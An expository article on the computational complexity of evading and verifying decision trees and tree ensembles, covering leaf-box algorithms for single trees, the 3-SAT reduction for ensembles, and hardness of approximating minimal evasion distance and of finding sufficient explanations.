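# The computational complexity of evading and checking tree models

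## Tree models, evasion and the complexity classes used

A decision tree classifies an input by passing it through a sequence of tests, each comparing one feature with a number, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Practitioners usually combine tens or hundreds of trees into an ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees. On tabular data (rows of customers, patients or transactions, with a column for each feature), these ensembles are a standard choice, and *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) notes that they sometimes outperform neural networks.

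To evade a tree model is to change an input slightly so that the prediction flips. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) states this as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the nearest input to a given one that the classifier labels differently. The paper was motivated by security problems, such as spammers making small edits to get a message past a filter. The distance to the nearest such input also matters to anyone who wants to guarantee that a typing error or a small lie in a row of data will leave a decision unchanged. This distance is quick to compute for a single tree. For an ensemble the problem is NP-hard, so no method can be both exact and fast on every model unless P = NP, which most specialists doubt.

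### Trees, leaves and ensembles

Take a lender whose table has two columns, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and whose model consists of three small trees:

- Tree A: if income ≤ 40, deny; otherwise approve.
- Tree B: if debt ≤ 10, approve; otherwise deny.
- Tree C: if income ≤ 42, deny; otherwise, if debt ≤ 30, approve; otherwise deny.

Each "if" is a threshold split, which pairs one feature with one number. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a row goes left when its value for that feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise. Trees A and B each have one split and two leaves, so they are stumps. Kantchelian and colleagues leave out "oblique" trees, whose tests mix several features. Ensembles seldom contain oblique trees, partly because they take so much computation to build.

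Each split tests a single feature, so the rows that reach a given leaf form a leaf box, the product of one interval per feature. At the root, each interval is the whole number line, and every split on the path to the leaf trims one of them. The approving leaf of Tree C has the box with income in (42, ∞) and debt in (−∞, 30]. The boxes of one tree never overlap, and together they cover every possible row.

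Now suppose an applicant has an income of 36 and a debt of 13. All three trees deny. In a voting ensemble each tree outputs a class and the majority class is the prediction, so this applicant needs to win over two trees. (A vote can tie when the number of trees is even, and *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* points out that a random forest need not assign every input a unique class. A tie-breaking rule has to be part of the model before "different prediction" means anything.)

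In a sum-ensemble, the form that gradient boosting produces, each leaf holds a score instead of a class. The model adds up the scores of the leaves that the row reaches and compares the total f(x) with a threshold, usually zero. If approve counts as +1 and deny as −1, the lender's vote becomes a sum-ensemble, and the applicant scores −3. Any two-class vote can be converted this way, which is why Chen and colleagues can treat boosted trees and random forests with one formula, the sign of a sum. The reverse conversion fails because scores can differ in size. If training had put +3 on the approving leaf of Tree B, a row with income 36 and debt 10 would score −1 + 3 − 1 = +1 and get the loan, even though two of the three trees gave it −1. So a fast algorithm for sum-ensembles also works for two-class votes, but a hardness proof for sum-ensembles needs an extra argument before it applies to votes.

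### Measuring a change to a row

Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance. Kantchelian and colleagues use four, and for the applicant above (with the plain ±1 scores), the smallest change depends on which one is used.

| Distance | Definition | What a budget of ε allows | Cheapest flip for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that differ | rewriting up to ε fields, by any amount | 1: raise income past 42 |
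| L1 | sum of the absolute differences | a total amount of change, on one field or several | 6: raise income past 42 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared differences | small changes to several fields more cheaply than one large change | 5: raise income past 40, cut debt to 10 |
| L∞ | largest absolute difference | moving every field at once, each by up to ε | 4: raise income past 40, cut debt to 10 |

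The last column gives the minimal evasion distance, r*, in each norm. Raising income by a little over 6 changes the outputs of both Trees A and C. Raising it by a little over 4 and cutting debt by 3 changes the outputs of Trees A and B, at a distance of 7 in L1 but only 5 in L2. The "little over" is needed because an income of exactly 40 still fails Tree A. In such cases, evasions can get arbitrarily close to distance r*, but no row at exactly that distance flips the decision.

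The right distance for tabular data depends on the threat. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that L0 fits an attacker who can change only a few features. For example, a forged payslip changes one field, perhaps by a lot. L∞ fits rounding or measurement error that changes every column slightly. Under L∞ each feature has its own limit, so changing income doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change debt. Under the other distances, one limit covers all the features, so changing one leaves less room to change the others.

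Measuring distance between rows of a table raises problems that mostly don't arise with images. Columns come in different units, so adding dollars to years makes sense only after someone has chosen a scale for each. Kantchelian and colleagues note that on binary features L1 and L2 reduce to L0, while the L∞ distance between any two different rows is always 1, so it doesn't show how much they differ. They also allow an L0 with a separate weight for each field, which suits forms on which some entries are easier to fake than others. None of these distances measures whether a real person could make the change.

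### Three problems that go by one name

The hardness proof of Kantchelian and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding whether any input, at any distance from the original, receives the other label. For the lender, this means asking whether the model would approve any conceivable applicant. This problem is already NP-complete for sum-ensembles in general.

Given a tree model, a row x and a radius ε, the evasion question is whether some input within ε of x receives a different prediction from x. Its complement, the robustness question, is whether all inputs within ε of x keep the same prediction. A third task is to compute r*, which is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

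We can answer the evasion question by computing r* and comparing it with ε. If the two are equal, we must also check whether the boundary counts. We can decide whether the other label ever occurs by answering the evasion question for a radius large enough to reach past every threshold in the model. For the applicant, an L∞ radius of 20 is enough.

Finding r* from answers to the evasion question takes a binary search, as Chen and colleagues point out. Under L∞ the search can be exact, because r* must equal the distance from one of the input's feature values to a threshold on that feature. The applicant's four candidates are 3 and 17 from the debt thresholds and 4 and 6 from the income thresholds. At radius 5, between the middle two candidates, the answer is yes (income 41, debt 10), so r* is 3 or 4. At radius 3.5, only Tree B is within reach, so the answer is no and r* = 4. A model with a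 thousand splits would need about ten questions.

L0 is simpler still because r* is a whole number no larger than the number of columns. For L1 and L2, there are too many candidates to list, but they lie on a grid. If all thresholds and feature values have b decimal places, every possible L1 distance is a multiple of 10⁻ᵇ, and every possible squared L2 distance is a multiple of 10⁻²ᵇ. The number of steps needed to halve the range until one grid point remains grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The evasion question and the computation of r* are therefore equally hard up to a modest factor, so proofs can use the yes/no version, which is the kind of problem that complexity classes classify.

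### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how running time grows with the length of the input. Here the input consists of all the splits and leaf scores, the row and the radius. A problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it correctly in time bounded by a polynomial in that length, such as its square or cube.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples, because a finished puzzle is easy to check even if it took a long time to solve. The definition does not require the certificate to be easy to find. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. Every problem in P is in both classes, because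 the checking procedure can solve the problem itself without a certificate.

A factor is an obvious certificate that a number is not prime. A short certificate that a number is prime is much less obvious, and mathematicians have had one only since the mid-1970s. In 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a number is prime, which showed that the problem is in P.

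A polynomial reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B has a polynomial-time algorithm, then so does A. Reducing a known hard problem to B therefore shows that B is hard too. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

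Every statement below that a problem has no fast algorithm depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96% as of late November 2026.

"NP-complete" is also often misread as "takes exponential time". That reading relied on a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported at the time that no independent expert had yet validated the proof, and that the algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, which leaves P versus NP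 open. A month later Aaronson wrote of the refutation as settled. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) refers to the exponential complexity of checking tree ensembles, which is best read as a description of the known algorithms. The theorem rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP.

### Which answer has a short proof

Much of the literature, including Chen and colleagues and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, says that "verification" of tree ensembles is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues define verification as deciding whether *every* perturbation within ε keeps the label, and call that NP-complete, but in their proof for stumps the answer is "yes" when an evasion exists. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) uses "NP-complete" for computing minimal perturbations, which is not a yes/no problem and so cannot be in NP. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*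 (2024) uses the more careful term "NP-hard", which is correct if a reduction may call a solver and reverse its answer.

Strictly, the evasion question belongs to NP. The certificate is the altered row, which anyone can run through the trees, in time at most proportional to the size of the model, and then compare with the original to measure the distance. The row needs few digits, because it matters only which side of each threshold its values fall on and whether it stays inside the radius. The robustness question belongs to coNP, since the same altered row proves that the answer is "no". Because the evasion question is NP-complete, the robustness question is coNP-complete. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) follows the strict usage for a related "for all" question, which asks whether holding some features fixed guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. It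 places this question in a "co" class of parameterised complexity, which studies how difficulty depends on one chosen quantity, such as the number of trees.

For running time the slip is harmless. An algorithm for either question answers the other if one swaps yes and no.

It is easier to prove that a row is not robust than to prove that it is. To show an auditor that a row is not robust, a lender needs only one permitted alteration that changes the model's output. The auditor can check it in milliseconds without trusting whoever found it. To show that a row is robust, the lender could list every combination of leaves, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8 to the power 100 combinations. Cleverer arguments shorten the list for many models. But if every robust row of every ensemble had a short, quickly checkable proof, a coNP-complete problem would lie in NP, and NP would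 equal coNP. Most theorists doubt this, as they doubt that P = NP. NP ≠ coNP would imply P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. So even a lender with unlimited computing power, certain that a row is robust, may have no short proof to give anyone else.

This is a statement about the worst case. Plenty of particular rows have short proofs of robustness, and practical verifiers live on them.

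### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it outputs "robust" only for robust rows, and complete if it outputs "robust" for every robust row. An exact check is both, so it always answers the evasion question correctly. Wang and colleagues call the exact task "complete verification" and allow other verifiers to be sound but incomplete, which means they may fail to confirm that a robust row is robust.

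The loan model shows how that happens. A fast check takes the best score that the attacker could get from each tree separately within the radius, and adds up the results. If the total is not above zero, no evasion exists, because the attacker cannot get a higher total than the sum of these separate best scores. For the applicant at an L1 radius of 5, Tree A (a little over 4) and Tree B (3) are within reach but Tree C is not. The total is +1, so the check outputs "unknown". But the row is robust at that radius, since r* in L1 is 6. The attacker can reach Tree A or Tree B but not both, and the check counts both because it treats the trees separately. The largest radius it can confirm is 4. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier bound that combines the trees' separate bounds in this way, and count it as a special case of their own method.

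That 4 is a certified lower bound on r*, a radius proven to contain no evasion. An attack that finds an evasion gives an attack upper bound, which may be too high. Suppose an attack finds the row with income just over 40 and debt 10, at an L1 distance of about 7, and stops there. Then r* lies between 4 and about 7. An attack that finds no evasion does not prove that none exists, because its search may have missed one.

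The gap also affects the percentages reported for whole test sets. Wang and colleagues distinguish empirical robust accuracy, the share of rows that the model classifies correctly under a particular set of attacks, from certified robust accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier can confirm as robust. The true share lies between the two, and only an exact check on every row will find it. The attack-based estimate has been less reliable, since stronger attacks later broke many defences that had scored well on it.

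## A single decision tree: minimal evasion in polynomial time

When the model is a single tree, computing r* exactly takes little more than one traversal of the tree. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues computes every leaf box, measures the distance from the row to each box with a different label, and returns the smallest distance.

### Boxes and distances

Each split on the path down from the root narrows one interval of the box. If a node tests whether feature t is at most η, and the current interval for t is (l, r], the left child gets (l, min(r, η)] and the right child gets (max(l, η), r]. If a path contains contradictory tests, such as x1 > 5 followed by x1 ≤ 4, its box is empty and the algorithm must skip it, because no row can reach that leaf.

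The distance from a row to a box can be worked out one feature at a time. If the row's value v lies in (l, r], that feature needs no change. If v is above r, it has to fall by v − r, and if v is at or below l, it has to rise by l − v. Writing ε(x, B) for the list of these changes,

r* = min ‖ε(x, B)‖, over the boxes B of all leaves whose label differs from that of x.

Take a tree whose root tests x1 ≤ 5. If the test passes, the tree rejects when x2 ≤ 8 and accepts otherwise. If it fails, the tree accepts when x2 ≤ 3 and rejects otherwise. The row (3, 5) goes left twice and gets a rejection. Two leaves accept:

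| Accepting leaf | Change needed in (x1, x2) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 8 | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 3 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

The first leaf is nearer in L0 and L1, and the second is nearer in L2 and L∞. So r* is 1 in L0, 3 in L1, 2.83 in L2 and 2 in L∞.

As with the loan applicant, a value that has to rise must go past the threshold, so no evasion achieves these distances exactly, except for the L0 distance. A value that has to fall can stop on the threshold. For example, lowering x2 to 3 gets the row (6, 5) accepted at a distance of exactly 2.

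This matters when ε equals r* in the evasion question. To handle that case correctly, a program has to record, for each leaf, whether some row in the box is at exactly the computed distance. In L1 and L2, such a row exists only if every change is downwards. In L∞, this condition applies only to the features with the largest change, since the others can overshoot slightly without increasing the distance.

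A different error arises in L0 when x1 is exactly 5 and a leaf needs x1 > 5. The required change can be arbitrarily small, so the distance formula gives 0, but any change to x1 counts as one edit. The formula that Wang and colleagues give for all norms treats the box as closed, so it undercounts by one in this case. If x1 and x2 only take whole values, "just over 8" means 9 and "just over 5" means 6, so r* in L∞ rises from 2 to 3.

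### What it costs

The algorithm runs in O(nd) time on a tree with n nodes and d features, because it writes down up to n boxes with d intervals each. For 1,000 nodes and 50 features, that is about 50,000 small steps.

Chen and colleagues also give an O(n) version for L∞, which never stores the boxes separately. It keeps one current box and one number p, the distance from the row to that box. Each split narrows one interval, so p either stays the same or rises to the gap between the row's value and the new threshold. When the walk goes back up, it restores the old interval. The work at each node is then constant, however many columns the table has. (Their listing starts the best distance found so far at 0. It has to start at infinity, or the answer will always be 0.)

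Wang and colleagues extended the O(nd) method to every Lp norm, including L0. Moving each value that lies outside its interval to the nearer end, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives the nearest point of a box. This makes every change as small as possible, so the same point is nearest in every norm. The faster walk extends too, and can keep a running sum of the changes for L1 or of their squares for L2, replacing one term at each split.

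Some features can also be harder to change than others. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, proved that the same rule works whenever the total cost is a sum of convex functions, one per feature, each of which is zero at the feature's current value. A lender could therefore treat a thousand dollars of extra income as ten times harder to fake than a thousand dollars less debt. They study how to tell a rejected applicant what to change, and point out that this is formally the same problem as finding an evasion. Taking the best point in each accepting leaf also gives the applicant several options. They also tested an earlier method for forests, which pushes the row down each tree towards a leaf. It had been claimed to be optimal for a single tree, but in their experiments it was not.

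### Why one tree is easy

A tree's prediction jumps at every threshold, and the rows it accepts may form many disconnected pieces. General-purpose optimisation does badly on such problems. But the pieces can be read directly from the tree. Each leaf gives one piece, so there are only as many pieces as leaves, and each piece is a box in which the features don't constrain one another. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state as a theorem, with a proof they call obvious, that the best point overall is the best of the best points in each leaf.

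A single tree also has short proofs of robustness, which ensembles are believed to lack. A proof that the row (3, 5) is robust at an L∞ radius of 1.5 can name, for each accepting leaf, one feature that would have to change by more than 1.5. Reaching the first leaf requires raising x2 by 3, and reaching the second requires raising x1 by 2. Such a proof is never much longer than the tree. In an ensemble, the regions are intersections of boxes from several trees, and there can be exponentially many.

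The argument depends on the regions being few and each being easy to search. Constraints on which rows are possible can make a region hard to search, and other kinds of rule-based model have too many regions.

### Constraints between features

Suppose x1 and x2 are shares of a budget, so that x1 + x2 can't exceed 9. Moving (3, 5) to the edge of the first accepting leaf gives (3, 8), which exceeds the budget. The nearest permitted point in that leaf is now close to (1, 8), at an L1 distance of 5 instead of 3. The second leaf is still at distance 4, so it is now the nearer one in L1.

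Adjusting each feature separately no longer works, but the problem inside each leaf is still easy. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada observe that if the constraints are linear and the features are real numbers, a linear cost gives one linear program per leaf and a quadratic cost gives one convex quadratic program per leaf. Minimizing L1 or L∞ distance can be written as a linear program with extra variables, and squared L2 distance is quadratic. Standard methods solve both kinds of program in polynomial time. The same approach also works for oblique trees, whose splits test a weighted sum of features and whose regions are polytopes (shapes with flat sides) instead of boxes.

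Many constraints in real tables are linear, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. A debt-to-income ratio is nonlinear, but for positive incomes the test "ratio ≤ 0.4" is equivalent to the linear test "debt ≤ 0.4 × income". So the linear program still works if the distance counts only changes to debt and income.

The boundary needs more care than before because solvers work with closed regions. If the budget is 8 and neither share can be negative, a solver will return (0, 8) as the nearest point of the first leaf. The tree rejects that row, and no permitted row reaches the leaf. A second linear program can detect this by maximising the margin by which the strict inequalities hold. The leaf is reachable only if the maximum margin is above zero.

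L0 is an exception, because the number of edited fields is not a convex function of the edit. Finding the solution of a system of linear equations Ay = b with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard, and this problem reduces to L0 evasion of a stump. The row has a field for each entry of y and one more field s, all currently 0, and any edited row must satisfy Ay = sb. The stump accepts when s > 0. In any accepted row, y divided by s solves the original equations, so the accepted row with the fewest edits gives the sparsest solution.

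Whole-number columns add no difficulty if no constraint links them, because each can move to its nearest allowed value. A column of categories is similar, since the algorithm can try the categories one by one. But when linear constraints link whole-number columns, a single leaf can be hard in any of the four norms. The reason is the 0-1 Knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. As Wang and colleagues state it, each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some subset weighs at most C in total and is worth at least D.

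Now imagine a form with a tick box for each item and one extra box, all blank. The form has two rules:

- The ticked items may weigh at most C in total.
- The extra box may be ticked only if the ticked items are worth at least D in total.

Both rules are linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. The tree is a stump that accepts when the extra box is ticked. It rejects the blank form, and it accepts some permitted form exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. If the radius allows any set of ticks, the evasion question is therefore NP-complete for a tree with one accepting leaf. The difficulty comes entirely from the rules about which forms are permitted.

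### Decision lists and decision sets

For a single decision tree, finding the fewest yes/no features to change takes polynomial time. This number is r* in L0. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) credits the result to Barceló and colleagues, and shows that the same problem is NP-hard for decision lists and decision sets, although both look at least as simple as a tree. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the class. A decision set has unordered rules that all give one class, and a default class for rows to which no rule applies.

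Consider a decision set that accepts a row if a and b are both 1, if b and c are both 1, or if c and d are both 1, and otherwise rejects it. It accepts the row in which all four are 1. Getting that row rejected means breaking all three rules, which takes at least two changes, such as setting b and c to 0. In general, finding the fewest changes is the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. Hitting set is NP-hard, and the proof by Ordyniak and colleagues turns each set into a rule.

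The opposite direction is easy for a decision set. A row that gets the default rejection only has to satisfy one rule, and each rule describes a box, so the leaf-box method works with rules in place of leaves. But the default region, where no rule applies, is not a box, and splitting it into boxes can take exponentially many. Suppose there are m rules of the form "accept if aᵢ and bᵢ are both 1", each with its own pair of features. A tree that computes the same function needs at least 2ᵐ rejecting leaves. Consider the 2ᵐ rows with exactly one 0 in each pair. The path to a leaf that rejects such a row must test every feature that is 0 in the row, because changing any of them to 1 would cause an acceptance. No two of these rows can therefore share a leaf.

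Even deciding whether any row gets the other label is NP-hard for these models. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this for rules with at most three tests each. For a tree, reading the labels on the leaves that rows can reach is enough.

Short rules do help if the evasion is also small. Ordyniak and colleagues' algorithm picks a rule with the other label and makes the changes it requires. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm has to make one of that rule's tests fail, so it tries each test in turn. With at most a tests per rule and at most k changes, the time is proportional to aᵏ times the square of the list's length. For a = 3 and k = 4, aᵏ is only 81.

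### The smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction

A lender might also want to tell an applicant which features settled the decision. A set of features is sufficient if every row that agrees with the applicant's on those features gets the same prediction. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, credits Barceló and colleagues with proving that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for one tree.

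Both problems can be solved from the leaf boxes. Each leaf with a different label gives a list of the features on which the row falls outside that leaf's box. In the example above, the lists for the row (3, 5) are {x2} and {x1, x2}. The smallest L0 evasion changes the features on the shortest list. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every list, because a leaf is out of reach exactly when a feature on its list is held fixed. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore the hitting set problem again. In the example, x2 alone is sufficient, since with x2 = 5 the tree rejects whatever x1 is.

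*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that small trees can produce hard collections of lists. The proof starts from minimum vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. The tree has one yes/no feature per point. It first tests a point u. If u is 0, the tree accepts only if all of u's neighbours are 1. If u is 1, the tree deletes u from the network and repeats the process with another point. The tree accepts the row of all 1s, and each link produces one rejecting leaf, whose list is the two ends of that link. The smallest evasion is trivial to find and always changes two features, but the smallest sufficient set is a minimum vertex cover.

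A proposed set is easy to check by deleting the branches that the fixed features rule out and seeing whether the remaining leaves all have the same label. Ordyniak and colleagues use this check to start with all the features and drop them one at a time while the set stays sufficient, until nothing more can be removed. The result can be much larger than the smallest sufficient set. If the network is a hub with 100 spokes, the hub alone is sufficient, but a procedure that drops the hub first must keep all 100 outer points. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* reports that even the smallest set can be found in polynomial time for linear models, so a tree is not easier than a linear model on every question.

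Requiring the set to preserve the prediction for only a fraction δ of the ways to fill in the other features doesn't make the problem easier. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest such set, or even one from which no features can be removed. Dropping features one at a time fails because fixing an extra feature can lower the fraction as well as raise it.

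Kozachinskiy shows that approximation is hard too. With its parameter set at 1/4, his theorem compares two cases for a tree with 10,000 yes/no features. In one, fixing some set of at most 10 features preserves the prediction for 75% of completions. In the other, fixing fewer than 9,990 features never preserves it for even 25%. As the number of features grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two cases apart unless the satisfiability problem for logical formulas has a quasi-polynomial algorithm (one with a running time such as n to the power log n). Ruling out such an algorithm is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

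## Tree ensembles: the reduction from satisfiability

In an ensemble, a row's score depends on the combination of leaves it reaches, so searching each tree's leaves separately no longer finds r*. Kantchelian and colleagues proved, with a short reduction from 3-SAT, that no method finds r* quickly for every sum-ensemble unless P = NP. A year earlier, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, had proved that a closely related problem is NP-hard. They wanted to find the easiest way to move a row into a desired class, as advice for doctors and businesses rather than as an attack.

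### One tree for each clause

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, all of which have to be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (not a or not b or not d).

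With four variables there are only 16 assignments to try, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰.

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the formula into a sum-ensemble with one feature per variable, where a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree of depth three that tests its variables one after another. As soon as one literal turns out to be true, the row lands in a leaf with score +1. Only one path makes all three literals false, and its leaf has score −m, where m is the number of clauses. The tree for the second clause is:

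- If a ≤ 0.5, +1; otherwise, if b > 0.5, +1; otherwise, if d > 0.5, +1; otherwise −4.

Now run two rows through the four trees, writing each row as (a, b, c, d). They differ only in d.

| Tree | Path to the leaf with −4 | Score of (1, 0, 0, 0) | Score of (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 0.5, b ≤ 0.5, c ≤ 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | a > 0.5, b ≤ 0.5, d ≤ 0.5 | −4 | +1 |
| 3 | b > 0.5, c > 0.5, d ≤ 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
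| 4 | a > 0.5, b > 0.5, d > 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | −1 | +4 |

The first assignment makes the second clause false, and that one tree outweighs the other three. The second assignment makes every clause true. In general, a row that makes j clauses false has the total

(m − j) − jm = m − j(m + 1),

which is m when j is 0 and at most −1 otherwise. The penalty has to be this large. If the bad leaf held −1 instead of −4, the row (1, 0, 0, 0) would total +2 in spite of its false clause.

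So some row has a positive total exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Writing down the trees takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, so the reduction takes polynomial time. The features can take any real value, and every row of real numbers corresponds to some assignment. For example, the row (0.7, −3, 0.2, 12) lands in the same leaves as (1, 0, 0, 1).

Each tree is trivial by itself, since three of its four leaves have score +1. The difficulty is choosing leaves that one row can reach together. Tree 1 gives +1 when a > 0.5 and Tree 2 gives +1 when a ≤ 0.5, but no row can reach both leaves. The fast check adds up each tree's best score without accounting for this conflict. Once the radius is large enough to put every leaf within reach, the total is +m for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the check has to output "unknown". If no two trees shared a feature, there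 would be no conflicts, and the fast check would be exact under L∞.

The problem stays NP-hard even when the depth is reduced from three to two. Kantchelian and colleagues also point out that the proof is about ensembles in general, so the ones that training produces may still be easy to evade. Solvers do finish on many trained ensembles.

### A certificate made of leaves

A list naming one leaf in each tree can serve as the short certificate that puts the evasion question in NP. Using leaves instead of an altered row avoids having to write out values that may have endless decimals. As Chen and colleagues observe, some row reaches all the named leaves exactly when their boxes have a point in common.

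Checking such a certificate takes three steps:

1. For each feature, find the largest lower end l and the smallest upper end r among the named boxes. A common point exists if l < r for every feature. (If l = r, the interval (l, r] is empty.)
2. Add the scores of the named leaves and check that the total has the other sign.
3. Measure the distance from the original row to the common region and compare it with ε.

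The common region is a box, so the third step uses the same formula as for a single tree, with the same care at the boundary. For L2, the checker can compare squared distances to avoid computing a square root. For 100 trees and 50 features, the check takes at most 5,000 interval comparisons and 100 additions.

In the example, the row (1, 0, 0, 1) reaches these leaves:

- Tree 1: a > 0.5
- Tree 2: a > 0.5, b ≤ 0.5, d > 0.5
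- Tree 3: b ≤ 0.5
- Tree 4: a > 0.5, b ≤ 0.5

The common region has a and d above 0.5, b at most 0.5, and no limit on c. Its total is +4. At (1, 0, 0, 0), only d is out of range, and it has to rise by 0.5. No shorter change works, because every threshold is 0.5 from the row's value. So r* is 0.5 in L1, L2 and L∞, and 1 in L0.

### Why the result holds for every distance

The proof uses no norm or radius. Finding any row with a positive total, however far away, is NP-complete. A program that could compute r* under some distance, or report that no evasion exists, would also decide whether such a row exists. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore state their result for any distance function, including weighted distances and distances designed for one application as well as the four norms.

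Turning a formula into an evasion question with a radius also requires a starting row with a negative total. Choosing values of 0 and 1 that make the first clause false gives such a row. The effect of the radius then depends on the norm.

Under L∞ the answer changes character at 0.5. Below that radius no feature can cross its threshold, so the row keeps its leaves and is robust. Above it every feature can take either side independently, all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables are within reach, and the evasion question is the original 3-SAT problem. (At exactly 0.5, a feature at 1 can drop to its threshold and count as false, but a feature at 0 can't rise far enough to count as true.)

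In the other norms, some radii reach only some of the assignments. Crossing k thresholds requires a distance of k/2 in L1, √k/2 in L2 and k in L0, so the whole set of assignments comes within reach only at about n/2, √n/2 and n. When the radius allows only a few crossings, this construction is easy to search. The search picks a clause that is currently false. Any satisfying assignment must change at least one of the clause's three variables, so the search tries changing each in turn, then repeats with the next false clause. After k rounds it has tried at most 3ᵏ sequences of changes. An L1 radius of 2.6 allows five crossings, so there are at most 243 sequences to try, even if the formula has thousands of variables.

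The hardness does not depend on the value 0.5. If the row's values are all 0 and every threshold is 0.001, the L∞ question becomes hard when ε is just above 0.001, so a small ε does not guarantee an easy check. The search space depends on how many thresholds lie within the radius, and the conflicts come from features that several trees share.

### Estimating r* is also hard

A lender could object that this hardness is irrelevant to its model, because it can run last year's customers through the trees and find some that the model approves. Once an input with the other label is known, finding the nearest one might be easy, at least approximately.

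One extra stump is enough to answer this. The argument is a derivation from Kantchelian and colleagues' construction, and their proof doesn't itself deal with approximation. Start with the clause trees and a row of 0s and 1s that makes the first clause false. Then add a new feature z, equal to 0 in that row, and a stump:

- If z ≤ M, 0; otherwise m² + 1.

The lowest total that the m clause trees can produce is −m², when all of them output −m. So every row with z > M has a positive total, and anyone can see how to evade the model by changing z. A row with z ≤ M has a positive total only if it satisfies the formula. Under L∞, for any M above 0.5, this gives

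- r* = 0.5 if the formula is satisfiable,
- r* = M if it is not.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned an estimate between r* and c times r*, for some constant c. With M = c, the estimate would be at most c/2 for a satisfiable formula and at least c for an unsatisfiable one, so the algorithm would solve 3-SAT. Therefore no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same is true of a polynomial-time verifier that always returns a certified lower bound between r*/c and r*, because multiplying its output by c would give such an estimate.

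In the four-clause example, M = 1000 needs a stump with leaves 0 and 17. The row (1, 0, 0, 0) with z = 0 has r* = 0.5 because the formula is satisfiable. If further clauses made it unsatisfiable, r* would be 1000. An estimate between r* and 100r* would be enough to tell the two cases apart, since it would be at most 50 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1000 if it is not. M can be far larger, because writing 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits. The factor that no fast algorithm can guarantee therefore grows exponentially with the length of the model's description.

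For L1 and L2, the argument needs only a larger M, such as cn, because a satisfying assignment is at most n/2 away in L1 and √n/2 away in L2. For L0, changing z counts as one edit however far it moves, so the stump is replaced with a tree that tests k new features in a row and gives the large score only if all k are above 0.5. Then r* is at most n if the formula is satisfiable and exactly k if it isn't, and setting k = cn + 1 separates the two cases.

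Scaling every column to between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the problem alone, because the clause thresholds can be very close to the row's values while the stump's threshold is far away. Rounding limits the problem, because if all values and thresholds have two decimal places, every non-zero r* under L∞ is at least 0.01, and the crude answer "1" is at most 100 times too high.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, proved a related theorem, also with an exponential factor. They study models that average the outputs of their trees, and their objective adds the squared gap between the prediction and a requested value to a weighted penalty for the change. Their reduction also gives each clause a tree, which outputs 0 if the clause is true and a huge number otherwise, and the requested prediction is 0. They make the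 number so large that any row with a false clause has an objective more than 2 to the power p(n) times the best possible value for a satisfiable formula, where n is the number of nodes in the model and p is any polynomial. An algorithm that guaranteed that factor would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

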